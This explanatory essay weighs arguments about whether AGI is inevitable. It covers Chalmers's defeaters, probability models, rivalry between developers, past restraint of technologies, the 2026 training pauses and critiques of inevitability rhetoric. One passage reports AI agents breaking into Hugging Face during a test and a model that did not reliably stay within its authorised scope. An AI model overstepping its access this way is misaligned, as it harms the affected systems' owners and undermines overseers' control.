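Good used the word "unquestionably" about only one step of his argument. In an earlier version, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could "probably" build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow only at that stage.

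In his better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good thought it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Good was urging people to act, which makes sense only if their actions could affect at least the timing.

Even the step Good considered unquestionable has a gap, because he went from saying that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines to concluding that an intelligence explosion *would* follow. The machine might never use that ability, or its owners might not let it.

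Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns this gap into an explicit condition. He writes "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within further decades.

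David Chalmers concludes that superintelligence is coming, but he qualifies this conclusion and every premise with the words "absent defeaters". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a lack of energy. Others involve motivation, because people may not want to continue or may prevent one another from doing so. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle, and it could apply to machines too. Designers might give AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors, or the systems might realise that successors would not be in their interest.

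In a post published by the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci read "absent defeaters" more broadly than Chalmers defines it, as the absence of anything that may get in the way. On that reading, the argument says little more than that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. Under Chalmers's definition, growth could stop without any defeater if each gain in intelligence produced a smaller one, and his argument would then be wrong. He does concede that the boundary is blurry, because a resource limit could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity never existed. If a shortage of electricity halted AI progress, a supporter could call the shortage a defeater and keep the argument, so Pigliucci's complaint is fair for some possible failures.

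In a reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) rightly concludes that superintelligence is "likely, but not quite inevitable" on this argument, and adds that how likely it is depends on how likely defeaters are. If a reader accepts all three premises but sees a 10 percent chance of a defeater at each step, the chance of superintelligence is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If the chance of a defeater at each step is 30 percent, the chance of superintelligence falls to about 34 percent. Chalmers gives no figures for defeaters, and says that considerations internal to AI cannot exclude them.

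He does discuss one situation in which a singularity might be inevitable. If the first AI+ system greatly valued creating more intelligent successors, he says, there might be nothing to stop it, though other AI+ systems might be able to block it if they already existed.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which he put forward in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and elsewhere, is about technology in general. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. Applying it to AGI requires assuming that AGI is physically possible, which is plausible, and that the work continues. Even with those assumptions, the conjecture does not predict when AGI will arrive.

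The best reason to believe the conjecture is that general progress makes each technology easier to build. As computers get cheaper and knowledge spreads, more people become able to build a given device, and it stays unbuilt only if all of them refrain. The history of invention is weaker support than it seems, because people can easily list the technologies that arrived but not the possible ones that nobody made.

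### Given enough time

People often assume that anything with some chance of happening each year must happen eventually. If AGI has a constant 2 percent chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving within a century is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent, and within three centuries it is 99.8 percent.

The result changes completely if the yearly chance shrinks. Suppose it starts at 2 percent and falls by 5 percent of itself each year, to 1.9 percent, then 1.805 percent and so on. The chance that AGI never arrives is

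(1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.019)(1 − 0.01805)...,

which comes to about 67 percent. The chance that it ever arrives is therefore only about 33 percent.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 87% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 2%, falling by 5% of itself each year | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Either 4% every year or zero, with even odds | 49% | 50% | 50% |
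| 2% in year 1, 2%/2 in year 2, 2%/3 in year 3 and so on | 10% | 14% | 100% |

If the yearly chances stay below 100 percent, AGI is certain to arrive eventually only when they add up to infinity. In the second row they add up to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. In the last row they add up to infinity, but so slowly that the chance of AGI within a million years is only about 25 percent. Even a correct claim that AGI must come eventually may therefore be useless for judging how likely it is in any period that matters to people.

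The yearly chance could fall if investors lose patience, as funders of AI research did in the 1970s and late 1980s, or if governments restrict the work. A forecaster's estimate should also fall with each year that passes without AGI. In the third row, the average chance starts at 2 percent and is below half a percent after fifty years without AGI, because the true figure is then more likely to be zero.

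The yearly chance could also rise, as it probably has in recent years with growing investment and AI's growing role in research. A rising chance makes AGI likelier soon, but for certainty, nothing can be allowed to end the effort first. If AGI has a constant yearly chance a of arriving, and something else has a yearly chance d of ending the work for good, the chance that AGI comes first is roughly

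a / (a + d).

If a is 2 percent, the result is 80 percent when d is 0.5 percent and 95 percent when d is 0.1 percent. AGI is certain only if d is zero. People who argue that every possible technology arrives in time are assuming that d is zero, and they rarely defend that assumption.

### The argument that nobody can stop alone

When people do defend persistence, they usually point to competition. AGI would give its owner a large advantage, and no developer can trust every rival to hold back, so each continues even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Chalmers heard a version of this argument at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

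Individual restraint is unreliable when many developers could build AGI. If ten developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. But their decisions need not be independent, since a law, a treaty or a frightening accident could stop them all at once.

The results of competition also depend on what developers want. The table ranks the outcomes for one developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the rival developer has the same preferences.

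| What the developer cares about most | What it does | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining an advantage | Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Gaining an advantage | Builds | 4 | 2 |
| Avoiding a shared danger | Holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding a shared danger | Builds | 3 | 2 |

Developers who care most about gaining an advantage over a rival do better by building AGI whether or not the rival does. Both therefore build it, although both would prefer that neither did. Developers who fear a shared danger want to build only if the rival is building, so an agreement to stop can last if each side can check what the other is doing. The argument that competition makes AGI inevitable works for the first set of preferences but not the second. Which preferences developers have depends on how dangerous they believe AGI is, and that belief can change.

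Rivalry can sustain funding for AI, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will solve the technical problem. In the 1980s, fear of Japanese dominance in AI helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, says the initiative failed to meet even its own goals.

### Technologies that people restrained or abandoned

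Countries have sometimes restrained a technology despite competition. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, so human cloning is probably biologically possible. There is still no verified case of a cloned human.

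Human cloning is the familiar example closest to what preventing AGI would require, because people held back before the first success. But it is a relatively easy case, since human clones offer no obvious military or commercial advantage, few people want them, and the high failure rate would harm mothers and babies. Even so, bans on such work are not completely effective. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite broad scientific opposition. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

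Supersonic passenger flight shows that a working technology can disappear for economic reasons. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. It was noisy and burned a lot of fuel, and few people could afford the tickets. AGI would presumably be far more profitable, so this example is only weak evidence that developers would abandon it. Supersonic passenger flight may also return, since in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

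Weapons are a harder case, because rivals gain from having them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely deployed them. The ban on biological weapons was much less successful at first, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly ran an enormous programme.

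Nuclear restraint limited the spread of an existing weapon, whereas preventing AGI would require stopping anyone from building the first system. Nuclear weapons also require uranium or plutonium, which only large facilities can produce in quantity, and inspectors can look for those facilities. Training the most capable AI models currently requires large data centres, which are also hard to hide, but this may not last. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. A limit on computing power would have to become stricter every year unless it also slowed the research that improves efficiency. These examples show that people have restrained powerful technologies, but not that restraint on something so profitable and easy to copy could last for centuries.

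### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused or delayed training several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

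OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after further incidents. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

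These decisions show that choices affect the timing of AI development, but not that development will stop. The pause in August lasted two weeks, and OpenAI then started its largest run. Competitors also continued, as the competition argument predicts, and Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The pauses came after concrete incidents, whereas no leading company stopped when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

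In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Earlier in the year, Amodei had called the transition to powerful AI inevitable. He can also ask companies to slow down without contradicting himself, if he thinks powerful AI is certain to arrive but can be delayed. However, if rivals can coordinate to slow down, it is harder to argue that they could never coordinate to stop. Slowing down would still be only limited evidence that they could stop, because stopping would require a much larger sacrifice from each of them.

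### Inevitability as rhetoric

Other researchers study how people use the claim that AGI is inevitable. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. His method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording presents events and authority. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and confident in tone, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and more hedged. Barkett finds the same four techniques in both:

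- The writer distances himself from prophets and hype, then makes sweeping predictions.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of human history instead of the result of particular decisions.
- He admits that there are risks but treats them as obstacles that people will overcome.
- He describes a future that seems to need his company, while saying little about its commercial interests.

Barkett calls the second technique "teleological naturalization". Altman, for example, lists the "Intelligence Age" as the next age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He also sums up years of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to fund that approach over others.

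This interpretation of Altman is persuasive, although Altman also writes that "human will" helps to pave the path, and people can withhold their will. Barkett is less convincing about Amodei. In one of the main passages Barkett cites, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards the rule of law and democracy, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei is describing political values there, not the arrival of AGI, and he does not call even those inevitable. Barkett would have better support in Amodei's statement elsewhere in the essay that AI development seems inevitable unless the risks derail everything.

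Barkett argues that rivals have reasons to sound different, so the similarity probably reflects the position their companies share. Two essays cannot establish this, and he accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may partly explain the similarity. He proposes studying other companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. He did not study readers, so he cannot say whether the essays persuaded anyone.

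*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how the promise of AGI can attract money for so long. Ordinary hype usually rises quickly and ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes it hard to check now. Promoters can describe AGI as close enough to need investment today but far enough away that they need not deliver it soon.

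Open-ended claims that AGI is coming fit this description well, but forecasts with dates, including some that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, fit it less well. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, the range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038, which is vague but checkable. The paper is theoretical and its author chose the statements it uses, so it can illustrate a pattern but not measure how common it is.

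The AI Now Institute focuses on who benefits from the claim that AGI is inevitable. It argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI, because people assume that if one company does not build AGI, another will. This gives governments an excuse not to regulate the systems already in use, and investors a reason to keep paying for data centres. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who by its account dismissed the climate costs of AI by arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it.

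Research of this kind can show how people use a claim and who gains from it, but not whether the claim is false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, but the drug may still work. If company heads would call AGI inevitable whether or not it was, their saying so leaves its probability unchanged. Their motives are a reason to ignore their confidence and look at other evidence, not to believe the opposite. Barkett similarly writes that his point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean.

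Claiming that AGI is inevitable may also help bring it about. Barkett draws on sociologists who found that promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. If investors fund AGI because they believe it is coming, their spending should not count as independent confirmation of the prediction.

### Stable trends and free decisions

Critics often accuse people who predict a singularity of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Sandberg replies that large trends can be stable even if nothing determines the individual decisions behind them, and that modellers normally start with the main structure and add such details later.

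His reply is logically correct. If 10,000 people each choose by tossing a coin, the share choosing heads will typically be within about half a percentage point of 50 percent, but with only five people it will typically be off by about 22 points. A handful of companies and governments make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, so their choices may not average out. But computer chips improved steadily for decades even though only a few companies made the most advanced ones, partly because the industry planned around the pace it expected.

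Stable trends can also end without anyone deciding to end them. Sandberg himself compares them to population growth, which accelerated for centuries. The acceleration stopped because millions of couples separately decided to have fewer children.
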